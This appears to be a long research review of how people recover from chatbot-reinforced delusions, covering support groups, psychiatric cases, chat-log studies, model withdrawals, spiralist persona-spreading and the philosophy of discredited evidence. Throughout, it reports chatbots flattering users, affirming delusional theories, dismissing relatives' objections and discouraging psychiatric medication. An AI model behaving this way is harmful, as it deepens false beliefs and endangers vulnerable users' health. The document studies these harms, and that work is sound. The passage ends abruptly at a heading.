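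Chad Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio, spent six months on a project to teach AI systems empathy, using ChatGPT from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. The therapy chatbot he was building failed whenever he tested it, but ChatGPT assured him that the project was real each time he asked. Then he saw a television report about Brooks and noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them. Like James, who recognized himself in a newspaper article, Nicholls learned something about ChatGPT, and this gave him an explanation for the failures he had already seen.

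These accounts probably overstate the role of the final event. People tend to remember a change of mind as having a turning point, but earlier disappointments may have mattered as much. Small's first missed date could have weakened her belief enough for the second to end it. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer who thought he was a visionary physicist, told Milton that he recognized the delusion only in October 2025, after his wife had left him. Her leaving had no bearing on whether his physics was right, but it may have made him willing to consider evidence he already had, or he may have been recovering anyway.

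### What a support group says helps

The Human Line Project, the Canadian organization behind Brooks's support group, has more experience with these recoveries than anyone else. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, has heard from over 400 people. The project's two online groups have more than 300 members. One group is for people who went through a spiral, and the other is for their friends and relatives.

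In *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, Dupré reports that new members write an introduction explaining what happened to them and read everyone else's. Some only read for a few days, or listen to a meeting with their camera and microphone off. According to Brooks, people begin to doubt their beliefs when they see how much their stories have in common. For example, a man who thinks only his chatbot has become conscious finds dozens of others whose chatbots told them the same thing. Members also talk with people who disagree with them and reply slowly, which James told NPR he had found hard to tolerate after months of using ChatGPT.

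Brooks and Brisson say they succeed most often with people who have already begun to doubt. That is plausible, but such people might have recovered without the group. The moderators also select for people with doubts. They now talk with applicants by video before admitting them, because in the early days people in the middle of a crisis joined and posted long, AI-written defenses of their delusions. Nobody has compared members with similar people who never joined.

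The moderators also find scientific delusions easier to break than spiritual ones. A mathematician can check a proof, but Brooks asks how anyone could tell someone their religious belief is wrong. Small's case suggests that the subject matters less than whether the belief makes a prediction. Her belief was spiritual, but it included a prediction that a woman would walk into a particular bookstore.

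Some people join the group while they still half believe, relapse by going back to their chatbot, and return three to ten days later. Moderators contact them while they are away so they know they can come back. These short relapses resemble those of some former members of high-control groups. Brooks also describes people who no longer need ChatGPT because they "see their delusion in everything," so taking the chatbot away from them would probably change little.

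### Recovery under medical treatment

Five clinical cases give more detail about treatment. Two appeared earlier: the Danish student in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, and the 26-year-old woman described by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT.

The other three are from 2026. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT told him his brain was "finally unboxed." Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, present a short vignette about a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages and confided in a chatbot he called Noah. Aquilina (2026), in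 *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers.

| Patient | Chatbot use | Other changes | Last reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish student | Continued on the ward | Hospital stay, benzodiazepines (sedatives) | No symptoms after seven months |
| Woman, 26 | Resumed after she left hospital | Antipsychotic started, then stopped; stimulant and antidepressant stopped, then restarted | Delusions returned within about three months, then cleared again |
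| Man in his thirties | Restricted | Antipsychotic for part of the time, sleeping pills, therapy, no more psychedelics | No psychotic symptoms after a second, six-week stay |
| Man, 19 | Reduced to brief supervised tasks | Antipsychotic injections, education about chatbots, a peer group | Weaker delusions after about three months |
| Girl, 13 | Parents confiscated her phone | Antipsychotic, benzodiazepines | Mania gone in three weeks, then depression and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder |

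Several things changed at once in every case, so none of the cases isolates the effect of taking the chatbot away. The student's case comes closest to showing that people can recover without that step. His doctors didn't know about ChatGPT's role while treating him, so they can't have prescribed a break from it. His delusions faded gradually after his discharge. He may have cut back on his own by then, and the sedatives, sleep and time may each have helped.

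The man in his thirties was the most explicitly cut off from the chatbot. His care plan said "no ChatGPT," and his family restricted his laptop. After two weeks of hospital treatment, he was sleeping normally and had more insight into his illness. At home he called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis." Soon afterward he entered a private hospital, where staff found him mildly manic again, with poor insight, even though his care plan had still restricted chatbots. He refused his antipsychotic and improved over the next few weeks without it. Continued medication is therefore unlikely to explain the last part of his recovery, but therapy, sleep, time, staying off drugs and staying off ChatGPT all remain possible explanations.

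Ending the conversations may also help indirectly, by letting treatment work. ChatGPT discouraged this man from taking his antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he first refused the drug. The 19-year-old believed that all chemicals are poisons, and Noah repeatedly agreed and encouraged him to skip doses. His psychiatrists switched him to long-acting injections so that he no longer had to decide every day whether to take his medication. According to Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, his stability closely tracked how well he kept to the injections. If a chatbot keeps someone from taking a drug that would help, ending the conversations could appear to cure the belief when the drug was mostly responsible.

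Lack of sleep could also explain a good deal. The woman had been awake for most of 36 hours before her first long session with ChatGPT, the man in his thirties had slept about five hours in six nights, and the girl had not slept for a week. In *Chatbots and delusions*, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard proposes that chatbots may contribute to mania less by reinforcing false beliefs than by, for example, lifting a person's mood, matching the pace of their racing thoughts and reducing their sleep. If he is right, sleep and medication should help a manic patient more than arguing against their beliefs would.

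Argument played little part in these recoveries. The psychiatrists treating the 19-year-old chose not to debate whether Noah was right. They talked about his relationship with the chatbot and pointed to specific harms, such as the risk of skipping medication. In four weekly sessions, they also explained that chatbots tend to flatter and are not clinicians. This approach discredited Noah without directly disputing the coded messages, and the patient later said he was disappointed in Noah for misleading him.

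The contrast with Brooks may reflect two different conditions. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change in the face of conflicting evidence. By that standard, a belief that someone gives up within an hour of a well-worded question might be an extreme mistake sustained by constant flattery, rather than a delusion. But the two are hard to tell apart from outside. A week earlier, Brooks had been watching for a black van, and his brother's warning had made no difference.

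### What 391,562 messages can show

Chat logs avoid one weakness of these stories because they record what people wrote at the time. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had an AI model label every message. They compared 560 of its labels with their own and found moderate agreement.

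About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After either side expressed romantic interest in a message, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are more involved may both write them and talk longer.

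The logs also show why contradiction often fails while someone is still talking to the chatbot. One user showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' opinions as evidence that the AI was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. ChatGPT also dismissed the objections of Brooks's brother. It might have talked Brooks out of Gemini's answer too, but he took each of ChatGPT's rebuttals back to Gemini, which responded to it.

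The logs can show very little about recovery. The researchers had no diagnoses or information on users' later mental health. When a log ends, the person may have recovered, entered a hospital, moved to another chatbot or kept the belief without a chatbot. One log ends because the user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers also left out logs without evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users.

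Still, one case in the logs suggests that people can stop trusting what a chatbot says and yet intend to keep talking to it. The user accepted that the chatbot might have lied, but excused it on the grounds that it had not known it was lying, and added that a true friend would not leave after one fight.

### Who tells these stories

People who recover from these delusions are much more likely to speak about them. Those who are still convinced don't think they have anything to recover from, and others have died. Brooks told Dupré that he gets as many emails from people who insist their discoveries are real as from people like Nicholls, but only people like Nicholls appear in news reports as examples of recovery. Some people may also never come to a doctor's attention. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who go through a "spiritual awakening" with a chatbot, which can be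 destabilizing but which nobody recognizes as an illness.

The main sources also overlap, so when they agree, they may be describing some of the same people. The five people CBS News interviewed belong to the Human Line's support group, as do many of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues analyzed. The 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* came through a form on the Human Line's website. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from an online community of people who had been through spirals, and Moore and colleagues say that many of them also supplied chat logs.

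The 185 reports can't be used to estimate a recovery rate either, because the form for relatives and others had no question about recovery, and the raters often disagreed about whether an account described a recovery (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Among the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months. The real median is probably longer, because some of those people still had symptoms when the report was submitted.

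One source is independent of the group. According to Futurism, Danish psychiatrists searched the health records of roughly 54,000 people with mental illnesses and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. In dozens of patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened symptoms. But the records show chatbot use only if patients mentioned it or doctors asked about it.

### Do chatbots cause these delusions?

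Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots cause delusions or only shape ones that would have arisen anyway. On the second view, chatbots are the latest of many technologies that people with psychosis have incorporated into their beliefs. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who thought a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Careful doctors can often find other causes. Shah and Morrin think drugs are the more likely explanation for their patient's mania. The 13-year-old had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. The 19-year-old already had delusions before he began spending his evenings with Noah.

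Some of the evidence that chatbots cause delusions comes from people without such a history. The Danish student had no mental illness, family history of it or drug use, and Brooks says he had never had mental health problems. Pierre and colleagues read their patient's chat logs and concluded that ChatGPT had clearly helped her first delusions to form, whereas a television might only feature in a delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a mathematical model in which a flattering chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user to false certainty. The model shows that this can happen without prior illness, but it doesn't estimate how often it does.

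OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That number doesn't settle whether chatbots caused the symptoms, because among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, proposing that a person's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, suggest viewing intense chatbot use as a behavioral addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis.

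These views predict different things about what happens when a person stops:

- If the chatbot creates the belief and keeps it going, the belief should fade once the conversations end, and stay away unless the person goes back.
- If the chatbot only gives an illness its subject, stopping should make little difference. The episode should respond to sleep and medication, and later episodes could come without a chatbot and have a different theme.
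- If both are needed, stopping should make a relapse less likely, but stress, drugs or lost sleep could still bring one on.
- If the habit works like an addiction, people should feel drawn back even after they have stopped believing.

The case of the woman who relapsed is the best test so far, and it points toward the second or third view. By her second episode, ChatGPT was running GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate." Pierre and colleagues say that her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Her lost sleep and changed medication could also explain the relapse. The girl's later depression also suggests an underlying illness. The Danish student's seven good months fit the first view better, but they would also fit a first episode of bipolar disorder, since people with that illness can be well for long periods between episodes. The Human Line members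 who go back for a few days fit the addiction view, but they may also go back because they still half believe in their discovery.

A belief that lasts after someone stops using a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot didn't cause it. Mania can continue for weeks after the sleepless nights that set it off, and a person who has spent months explaining a theory may have reasons for it that no longer depend on the chatbot. A quick recovery is also weak evidence that the chatbot did cause the belief, because some psychotic episodes end within weeks whatever people do.

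Many of those who recover don't give up chatbots entirely. The woman planned to use ChatGPT only for work, the man in his thirties cut down, and one of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed refused to stop because chatbots made them too productive. Anyone who goes back still faces some of the old risk. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how chatbots current at the time would continue 677 conversation histories, built from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported spirals. The chatbots still showed behavior typical of delusional spirals. A former user who reopened an old conversation would be giving the chatbot a history much like the ones in the test.

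## What happens when a provider withdraws the AI people were talking to?

When a company withdraws a chatbot, many users grieve, and some rebuild it on another service. No published study appears to have measured whether they go on believing what the chatbot told them.

Withdrawals by a provider should be more informative than cases of people who quit by choice, because the company cuts off convinced and skeptical users on the same day. Most of the evidence comes from the companion apps Replika and Soulmate and from OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

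### Three withdrawals

Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their AI companion. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied, "let's change the subject." On March 24, the company let people who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

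In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities about Replika. Negative posts rose from 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after it, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labeled as sad, and in 40 of them the writer was sad about having lost their Replika completely. The mood did not worsen in this way in early 2022 or after another update to the app, so the removal was very probably the cause. But the posts end less than four weeks after the removal.

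Restoring a companion may not fully undo the loss. In an experiment by the same researchers, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update that made their companion cold toward them. They rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company let them restore the old version. Even people with that option tended to feel that the companion was no longer the same one, rating this feeling at 70 out of 100, compared with 23 when the update changed nothing.

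The AI companion app Soulmate closed in the fall of 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had about a week's notice. In *Deletion, Departure, Death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, and many had decided with their companion what to do. Most coped by saving the companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

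In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days of a protest under the hashtag #keep4o, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai notes that people may exaggerate their grief for a public audience.

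### Grief is not the same as belief

A person can mourn something without thinking it had a mind. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. On a 100-point scale, they averaged 75 for a pet, 64 for their Replika and 47 for a favorite brand. Presumably few of them thought the brand loved them, so a high score for Replika is weak evidence that they thought Replika loved them.

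Protest is no better as a measure of belief. In Lai's data, posts that complained about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set, about 57,000 posts, by theme. The largest group (30%) covered people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. A novelist who simply found GPT-4o better at dialogue could have written many of these posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first reactions in several languages, examined how attachment affected people's acceptance of the change, not what they believed.

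Some evidence bears more directly on belief. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021, in which users felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to. These posts show what some users felt before the 2023 removal, but nobody seems to have asked the same people again afterward. Banks found that users variously understood their companion as a person, an idea, data, a platform or just a function. Those who described a literal death presumably still thought their companion had been alive, but they were answering within days of losing it.

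Besides taking away the companions people knew, the Replika update gave them a reason to change their minds. When a companion turns cold overnight, that is some evidence that it never loved its user. Many users found another explanation. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that they called their companions "cold," "hollow" and "lobotomized." "Lobotomized" implies that the company damaged a mind that was there before, although some users surely meant it figuratively.

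*What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum post summarizing research from the MIT Media Lab, reports that many users in five online communities think of the companion as separate from the company and the model that run it. They can therefore believe that it still exists but that the company has trapped, altered or censored it. Someone who reasons this way can keep the belief through any withdrawal, because they can blame the company for the companion's silence.

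These studies also didn't measure whether people still accepted the advice, diagnoses or theories that a withdrawn chatbot had given them. They didn't track whether people believed the AI was conscious or loved them, though the questions would not be hard to write. Kirk and colleagues, for example, asked about AI consciousness in their four-week trial.

### How people keep an AI after its provider withdraws it

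A withdrawn model may still be available elsewhere. Eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, software developers could still use some versions of it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"). That month, one campaigner held a live video conversation with GPT-4o. He was asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it did, anyone with enough computing power could run GPT-4o, and no company could withdraw it again.

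Users can also still read their old conversations after the AI is withdrawn. In July 2026 the Chinese chatbots Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features as new rules banned services that induce emotional dependence. Jiang (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), describes Cheng Yu, a restaurant owner who had lost her AI partner and scrolled through their old chats at night until she fell asleep. Someone whose old chats contain a chatbot's arguments for a false theory can likewise keep rereading those arguments, but gets no new encouragement from the chatbot.

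Users can also move a persona to another model. Millions of people share the same underlying model, and it becomes one person's companion mostly through text that the software supplies with each new question: a name, saved instructions and earlier messages. The model continues in the character this text describes. A user can ask the chatbot to summarize its personality and their shared history, save the summary, and paste it into a rival product. Jiang describes other users who exported chat logs of more than a million characters and loaded them into programs on their own computers. Sometimes the provider helps with the move. According to Sixth Tone, Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app.

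The copy is imperfect, and some people reject it. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of their persona. Lai found few stories of moving to another service and suggests that these users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. That may be right, but people who had happily moved elsewhere had less reason to post under #keep4o, which called for the model's return. GPT-4o also came back within days, so its users may have felt less need to move than Soulmate's users, who knew that their app was closing for good.

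Transferring a persona to a new chatbot can also transfer a belief. If the pasted text describes how the old chatbot woke up in April, or how it and the user discovered a new physics, the new chatbot starts from that account. Similarly, chatbots in the *DelusionEval* tests often continued other people's delusional conversations.

All this makes it hard to learn from a withdrawal how long beliefs last. Suppose 100 people believe that their companion is conscious when its app closes. Sixty rebuild it elsewhere, and six months later 54 of them still believe, as do 16 of the 40 who didn't rebuild it. A survey of all 100 would find that 70% kept the belief after losing the AI, but most of those 70 had rebuilt the companion and so never really lost it. Among the people who didn't rebuild it, only 40% kept the belief. Even that figure may be misleading, since people who already had doubts were probably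 less likely to rebuild.

### Spiralism after GPT-4o

The researcher Adele Lopez gave the name spiralism to quasi-religious ideas about "the Spiral," a symbol of AI consciousness, unity and growth. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez reports reading hundreds or perhaps thousands of users' accounts, mostly on Reddit. From about April 2025, many users announced that their ChatGPT had "awakened" and filled their accounts with texts that the chatbot had largely written.

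These users had their own tools for moving personas. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a spiralist persona in any chatbot, and "spores" are longer files that preserve a specific persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. One commenter on the post described restoring the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, although models that reason before answering tended to drop it.

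Lopez noticed the phenomenon starting to fade in August 2025. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up from March 2026, she reports that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral since then. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), The Verge later reported that posts about the Spiral fell sharply after GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, but that about half of Lopez's original accounts were still active and devoted to the topic.

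Lopez infers that the August withdrawal probably caused the first decline. The timing fits, but OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, so its absence can explain only part of a decline that lasted for months. Many users suspected that the restored version was weaker, which might explain some of the rest. Online enthusiasms also fade on their own, and moderators were removing these posts from general forums. Without a comparison group, such as accounts devoted to another fad of the same age, we can't tell how many accounts would have stopped anyway.

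She guesses from the 115 cases she had recorded that the total is between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. She also infers that the personas behave like parasites, getting users to spread them and often harming those users by reinforcing false beliefs. The posts show people spreading the texts, but they would look the same if people had their own reasons for spreading them. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that the language of parasitism has been mostly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

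The users' beliefs are also largely inferred. One commenter objected that Lopez had analyzed the texts closely but said little about what people thought of them. Lopez replied that most users seemed to take spiralism at least somewhat seriously, and that she had not wanted to psychoanalyze strangers. Users may keep pasting in the chatbot's messages without much conviction (one joked that people like them were "copy and paste bots"), or stop posting because they are tired of ridicule, even though they still believe.

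The accounts that stayed active show that the habit of posting can outlast a model's withdrawal. Many spiralist accounts drew little or no engagement, according to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), so in many cases admiring readers can't have been the main reason people kept posting. Access to another chatbot could have been. Users had moved their personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and Lopez produced similar behavior in a small Google model whose training data ended before spiralism took off. Withdrawing GPT-4o therefore removed the model that seems to have started most cases, but other models could still sustain them.

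Some people stopped using a persona but still cared about it. Lopez invites users who want to leave their AI but feel guilty about abandoning it to send her its description for safekeeping. Someone who accepts has quit the chatbot but may still think it has something like a self.

In the clearest accounts of people giving up the belief, they did so because something contradicted it, not because the AI was withdrawn. Lopez writes that users most often stopped believing when the chatbot told too blatant a lie. One user had believed for six months that their ChatGPT might be conscious, then showed its claims to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which challenged them. When the user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, it replied that it had been trying to please them. This confession helped end the belief, though Lopez cautions that it was probably flattery too, which makes it poor evidence about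 the chatbot's motives.

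## Is it irrational to keep a belief whose source is gone?

Losing contact with a source is no reason to give up a belief, but learning that the source was unreliable is a reason to lower confidence in the belief by as much as the source had raised it. Few people can work out how much that was, and philosophers disagree about what people should believe when they can't.

### What losing a source should change

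Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a herbal tea prevents migraines. A chatbot then describes three independent studies, each of which doubles the odds that the claim is true. His odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 0.67.

| What happens | Odds that the tea works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| He hears about three studies | 8 to 4 | 0.67 |
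| He stops using the chatbot | 8 to 4 | 0.67 |
| He learns that it invented one study | 4 to 4 | 0.50 |
| He learns that it invented two | 2 to 4 | 0.33 |
| He learns that it invented all three | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |

If he stops using the chatbot and his confidence drifts back toward 0.2 over the following months, he is forgetting, not correcting a mistake. But if he learns that the chatbot invented two of the studies, he should undo two of the three doublings of his odds.

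The table applies only if he learns nothing else from the discovery. But a chatbot that invented two studies may well have invented the third, so he should trust the third less until he has checked it.

Philosophers call information that weakens a justification a defeater. As McGrath explains, John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater counts against the claim itself, while an undercutting defeater weakens the connection between the evidence and the claim. For example, a wall that looks red is probably red. If you learn that red lamps are shining on it, its appearance is no longer good evidence of its color, but you have no reason to think it is white. Refuting a belief provides a rebutting defeater and discrediting its source provides an undercutting one, but removing the source provides neither.

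### Why the subtraction is hard

People subtract too little even when they can see all the evidence. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) tested this in experiments with 1,212 people. In the main version, a computer put a "truth ball," either blue or yellow, into a box with two blue and two yellow "noise balls." It then drew balls at random with replacement. Participants saw only the colors of the drawn balls and estimated the probability that the truth ball was blue.

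One blue draw should raise that estimate from 50% to 60%, and a second should raise it to 69%. If the computer then reveals that one of those draws was a noise ball, the estimate should return to 60%, just as it would after a yellow draw. But people's estimates moved only about half as far after a retraction as after an equivalent new draw.

Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to process because they mean nothing on their own. A yellow ball is evidence for yellow, but "that draw was noise" is informative only if you know the draw's color. People took longer to respond to retractions, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the computer retracted the latest draw, probably because they could go back to their previous estimate. That would rarely work in a long conversation with a chatbot, because the false claim is seldom the latest one.

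The participants had no reason to care about the color of a ball, so this difficulty doesn't depend on wishful thinking. They could also see the earlier draws on the screen. Someone who remembers a conclusion but not the evidence has a much harder task. If the man with the tea remembers only that he had good reasons, and a friend tells him that two of the studies never existed, he can't tell how far to adjust. His probability should drop from 0.67 to 0.33 if each study had doubled his odds, but only to 0.62 if each had raised them by a tenth.

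He may not know which of his reasons came from the chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, they were worse at remembering where an idea or sentence had come from if they had used the chatbot. They made the most mistakes when it had helped with only the idea or only the sentence, and they tended to be overconfident about their memory. People who develop a theory with a chatbot similarly mix their own contributions with the chatbot's, often for months.

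### Harman's argument

The philosopher Gilbert Harman made this limitation central to his theory of reasoning in *Change in View* (1986), which compares two accounts of when people should revise their beliefs. According to the foundations theory, a person should hold a belief only while they have a satisfactory reason for it. According to the coherence theory, a person may keep a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits with their other beliefs and they have no special reason to give it up.

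In a review of the book, Feldman (1989) sets out Harman's case against the foundations theory. The theory would require people to keep track of their original justifications. Harman argued that people generally can't do this, and shouldn't try because it would fill their minds with information they don't need. People who followed the theory would therefore have to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman concluded that people should give up a belief only when they positively believe their reasons for it are no good.

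This view would seem to excuse people who keep a belief after a debriefing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* explains that, on this view, they don't recall that the discredited evidence had convinced them. Such forgetting fits someone who has used a chatbot for months better than it fits the students in the firefighter experiments. Those students remembered the fake case studies but thought their belief no longer depended on them.

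Godden (2012) argues in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* that keeping the belief is irrational even on the coherence theory, because a debriefing gives people the kind of special reason that Harman requires. This argument is convincing when applied to people who realize that their belief depended on the discredited evidence, but less so for those who don't.

*Predictably Irrational*, a book chapter by the philosopher Quassim Cassam, discusses a person who keeps a belief after losing her evidence for it. Karen believes that she has a talent for science and music but not for history and philosophy, because of her test results. She learns that she received the wrong results, but keeps the belief. Cassam counts a belief as irrational only if it conflicts with the person's own judgment of their reasons. Karen isn't irrational in this narrow sense, because she doesn't realize that the results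 were her only evidence. She would be irrational if she realized this and kept the belief anyway. Even without realizing it, she is open to criticism for believing something she shouldn't.

Someone like Karen needs to learn that she has nothing else to support her belief, and telling her again that the results were wrong won't teach her that.

### A program that remembers its reasons

Computers can keep the records that Harman thought people couldn't. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief. Each reason lists other beliefs that must be present, and sometimes ones that must be absent, for that belief to hold. When a reason fails, the program traces everything that depended on it and drops any belief that has no other support.

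For example, the program might store the belief that a new theory can break encryption, supported separately by a successful test and an expert's agreement. It might then derive a second belief from the first, that it should warn the banks. If the test turns out to be faulty, the program keeps both beliefs. If the expert then withdraws their agreement, it drops both.

The program also rejects circular support. A man might trust his chatbot because it discovered a great theory, and trust the theory because a brilliant chatbot discovered it. The program would drop both beliefs unless one of them had other support. But it treats each belief as either held or not held, so it would not lower a probability from 0.67 to 0.33.

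Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, replies to Harman that a good method of revising beliefs doesn't have to imitate human psychology, and that people might do better with such a method than with their own memories. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, argues that a method isn't rational just because the alternative is too hard. He also suspects that checking how well a whole set of beliefs fits together would be harder still, even for a computer.

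Chatbot users with saved conversations already have part of the record that Doyle's program keeps. They can look up which claims the chatbot made and when, though not which ones convinced them. The limits of human memory are therefore a weaker excuse for them.

### Beliefs whose evidence people have forgotten

Most people can't say where they learned that India has more people than the United States, but it seems reasonable for them to believe it. Explaining why is known as the problem of forgotten evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes two main answers. One is that seeming to remember something gives a person some justification for believing it, unless they have reason to doubt it. The other is that the belief is justified if a reliable process, such as a good memory, has preserved it.

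David Christensen, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, gives more weight to what else the person knows. People can assume that they learned about India's population from a reliable source and that someone would have corrected them by now if they were wrong. Someone who simply decides that an unseen coin landed tails has no such background knowledge, so the belief isn't justified. Feldman similarly argues, against Harman, that a belief can gain a new justification after the person has forgotten the original one, so people can keep most of their beliefs without assuming that every belief is justified until something undermines it.

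This kind of support is much weaker for a theory that someone developed alone with a chatbot. If nobody else has heard the theory, the fact that nobody has corrected it is very little evidence that it is true.

A person may also forget a good reason to doubt a claim and now seem to remember only that the claim is true. If seeming to remember is enough to justify a belief, forgetting the reason for doubt has made this belief justified, and some philosophers accept that result. They may hold what *About Time (and Place and Memory)* calls a time-slice view, on which only a person's present situation directly matters. Two people with identical memories could then be equally justified, even if one learned the claim from a textbook and the other from a chatbot that made it up. On a historical view, the past can also matter directly, so one person may be better justified than the other. The dispute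 matters less once the second person learns that the chatbot made the claim up, because that knowledge is part of their present situation.

### When keeping the belief is reasonable

A person may have found independent support for the belief since the conversation. Suppose the man with the tea has read a real study that also doubles the odds. When he learns that the chatbot invented all three of its studies, he should end at 0.33, not 0.2. Someone who knew only about the invented studies might wrongly think he was clinging to a discredited belief.

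He may also have reason to doubt the person who corrects him. If he thinks the correction is as likely to be false as true, he should end up about halfway between 0.67 and 0.2, at 0.43. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) argues that the continued influence effect can be rational for this reason. As a group, the 101 participants made the assumptions about the sources' reliability that would justify the effect. But very few individuals could do the full calculation, so many who reached a defensible answer probably did so another way.

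In *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) state that continuing to rely on retracted information is rational if the source of the retraction is less credible than the original source, but not if it is at least as credible. People can respond sensibly to a correction from an equally authoritative source. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2025), 200 Americans read that one prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, and then that another had denied it. Their belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points on a 100-point scale after the accusation, then returned to roughly where it had started after the denial.

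How someone chooses what to retract also matters. If a fact-checker examines all of a chatbot's claims and retracts only two, a person can reasonably trust the rest more than before. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that this rational updating can look like continued influence. They avoided the problem by choosing at random which earlier draw to check.

These defenses work only if the remaining support is as good as it looks, and often it isn't, because the person collected it while they held the false belief. Suppose the man remembers a week when he drank the tea and had no migraine. If he treats this as another doubling of the odds, his estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.33. But someone who already believes in the tea will easily think of such a week. If he would have found one nine times out of ten if the tea works, and eight times out of ten if it doesn't, the memory should raise his estimate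 only to 0.22, even though it is accurate.

A chatbot makes this problem worse if it supplies supporting examples on request and rarely mentions counterexamples. But evidence that someone gathered while believing a falsehood can still be useful. If the man had recorded every cup of tea and every migraine for a year, the diary could be evidence for or against his belief about the tea, whatever his reason for starting it.

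### What a full reversal should aim for

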